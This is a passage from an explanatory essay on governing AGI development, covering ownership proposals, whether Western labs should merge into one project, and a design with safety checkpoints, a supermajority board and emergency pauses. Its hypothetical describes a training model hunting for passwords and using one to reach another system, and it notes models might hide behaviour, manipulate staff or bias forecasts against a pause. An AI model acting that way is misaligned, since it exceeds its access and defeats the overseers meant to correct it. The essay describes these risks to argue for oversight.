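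Other proposals stop short of full ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim's precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has produced electricity since the 1930s. Kim also describes proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Golden shares would affect safety more directly than Sanders's larger stake, because the government could block a company's dangerous decisions without being responsible for the company's profits.

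Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects all of these proposals, including small stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument about markets also applies to safety research, since nobody yet knows which methods will work and a single project might back the wrong one. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team to try to reduce this risk.

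The philosopher Nick Bostrom would make nationalization as difficult as possible. His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that investors around the world, including foreign governments, own the companies that build AGI. The US government would promise not to seize these companies, but could still block unsafe products or halt a company's development until it met government safety standards. This would separate the power to halt development from the work of building AGI. But in one version, the government would also buy shares in a single favoured company, subsidize it and hinder its competitors. The government would then lose money and prestige whenever it ordered a halt.

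By the end of 2026, some lab leaders also wanted the government to have the power to stop them without owning their labs. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in his November essay, wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

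### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, examines what would change if all Western AGI development moved into one project. It starts with the most obvious benefit, which is that a single project would have no Western competitors. Companies that fear their competitors have a reason to neglect safety.

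They think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Merging the labs would also end the competition that gives them reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Labs' behaviour in 2026 supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because its competitors might not pause, while OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators within hours of Anthropic's proposal. A single project would not have faced either of these competitive pressures.

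Hadshar and Davidson also argue that fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. In 2026, though, rival frontier labs exposed less than other outsiders did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems, Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5, and METR criticized Anthropic's evidence. A single project could keep some of this scrutiny by admitting outside evaluators, but comparisons of several labs' models on the same test would be harder to replace.

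A single project could widen or narrow the US lead over China. Pooling all the West's computing power might speed up the project and give it a larger lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and a large bureaucracy might slow the American project down. Even with a larger lead, the project might not pause. If leaders had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. The commission's recommendation could have this effect because it makes the race part of the project's founding purpose.

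The effect of centralization on security is also uncertain. A single project would be harder to steal from than several companies, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought suggests that centralization would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether one project would be better than several. Their best guess is that it would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure several projects adequately, if regulation fails to restrain the companies, or if China is unable to speed up. They also put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong aims below 10 percent, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably weigh the same considerations differently.

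They think the difference between a good project and a bad one is much larger than the difference between one project and several. For example, a central project could be allowed to train and test the most powerful models but required to share slightly weaker ones with private companies. Outsiders would then still have models close to the frontier to study.

### A detailed design for the project

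Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't argue for or against a single project. She asks how to make one less dangerous if the government creates it.

Her design starts with regular reports from the technical teams, including some tied to growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's published threshold for new tests was a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's threshold would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

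For findings too urgent to wait for a scheduled report, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The project would have to stop at fixed checkpoints: before a model's main training, before the further training that shapes its behaviour, before the project's own staff use it, and before it gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of its board approved.

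The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it binding power. Its members would be appointed in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise. To avoid making the new board too powerful, Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety and leave strategy to elected leaders and their officials.

Two other groups would work inside the project. An internal audit team would check whether people followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would only estimate the chance of catastrophe and would have no say in what to do about it. A 1983 report by the National Research Council recommended distinguishing between estimating a risk and deciding how to respond to it, but not necessarily separating the staff, for fear that they would stop talking to each other. She would separate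 them because people who badly want to win a race may lower their estimate of the risk without noticing.

She would also create a team to develop ways of checking whether countries obey a future AI treaty. This team could work outside the main project, with foreign partners and looser clearance rules, so it could employ some foreign researchers whom classification would otherwise exclude. Her seven safety features don't include a right for staff to publish research. This is a serious gap, because outside safety researchers would learn little from the project beyond what an inspector general chose to put in public reports.

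### One warning, from the night shift to the board

Suppose a junior technician is monitoring a large training run at two in the morning, and the run is already behind schedule. The model is meant to be learning to write software, but she notices that it has been searching for passwords it doesn't need and has just used one to try to reach another system.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a staff member who needs an emergency pause calls the senior colleague on duty, who can halt the run without anyone else's permission. Senior staff take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty so that it can't manipulate them.

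By three o'clock the technician has sent a written justification to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. They find the logs convincing, so within a few hours the warning goes to the board and to a senior official in the executive branch. The auditors want to know how the password got into the training environment. The risk team estimates what might happen if the run resumed.

An engineer proposes penalizing the model whenever it looks for passwords, so that training can restart by lunchtime. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against quick fixes like this because the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping. The team has to investigate properly and then present a safety case to the board.

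Resuming the run would take a supermajority of the board. If the board had five members and a two-thirds threshold, two doubtful members could keep the run stopped. Unlike the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia, the technician would only have to raise a credible doubt, and the people who want to continue would have to answer it.

Letting junior staff halt a run might take up little of the project's time. If 500 people had this power and each raised one false alarm every two years, the project would have about five false alarms a week. If staff resolved each one within an hour, the project would lose about 3 percent of its running time. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it. A spy could misuse the power, but would need senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour or so.

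It is less certain that the technician would make the call. She might believe that a false alarm would hurt her career, as many staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission believed about formal dissent. Routine practice alarms might help, because people who have stopped a run in a drill may find it easier to do so in a real emergency.

### Weak points in the design

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, but she thinks the project should never pass a checkpoint without one. She accepts that the project would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

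The government might not apply its safety checkpoints strictly. Officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would be under great pressure to accept weaker evidence at each checkpoint, even if they kept the checkpoints themselves. NASA did something similar when it formally waived its requirement for a backup seal on the shuttle's boosters. The board could make this harder by writing down, before each run, what evidence it would accept. For the next few years, the most convincing evidence might be about containment, such as proof that a model can't reach the internet, rather than about the model's aims.

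The proposed numbers are also unreliable. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a nuclear reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. They can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI models that escape control. She suggests that the risk team might eventually use the project's own models to improve its forecasts, but those forecasts could be biased if the models were disposed to avoid a pause.

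Choosing the board would be difficult because experts don't agree on who counts as an expert. In a survey of 111 AI specialists that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas saw the risk very differently from those who didn't. She would choose members who understand these risks. That seems sensible, though critics could fairly say it would fill the board with people who were already worried. A president who preferred speed could just as easily nominate distinguished researchers who had never studied the problem. She also expects the audit team to come from much the same small pool as the board, so auditors might be checking their friends' work.

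The line between technical and strategic questions is also blurred, as she concedes. Suppose the risk team estimates a 2 percent chance of losing control of the next model. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what would happen if the project waited, including what China would do. The board is supposed to set the acceptable level of risk and leave strategy to others, but it can't fully separate the two. Oppenheimer's advisory committee faced the same difficulty in 1949, when it gave advice on the hydrogen bomb on both technical and moral grounds.

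### If the President overrules the board

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the President order an immediate halt, but she doesn't say what happens if the board votes to stop and the President orders the project to continue.

A law that gave the board the final decision would provide some protection. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. But the seizure was public, and the mills' owners could sue. In a classified project, few people would know about an illegal order, and it is unclear which of them could challenge it in court.

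A president could also change the board's membership. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest analogy to her board. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Congress could forbid such removals, but the courts might not uphold the ban. Leaving seats empty would help a president less than it has at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, because the AGI project couldn't lawfully pass a checkpoint without its own board's approval.

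Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They point out that its safeguards would be policies that leaders can reverse, whereas companies can't decide to have no competitors. Forethought has not seen a convincing plan for solving this problem.

Technical controls might help. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would work only with a valid licence, though she mainly wants them for enforcing treaties. If board members held some of the keys, a president couldn't start a large training run alone. Such chips may take years to develop, and a government with physical control of the data centre could eventually replace them. But replacing them would take time and involve many people, some of whom might object or tell Congress.

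Congress would also need to learn of an override quickly. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and even they were told little. A law could require the board to notify the leaders of both parties within two days of any override, and could automatically cut off money for the disputed training run unless Congress voted to continue it. A determined president might still ignore the law, but would need the cooperation of the officials who release the money and the engineers who carry out the training.
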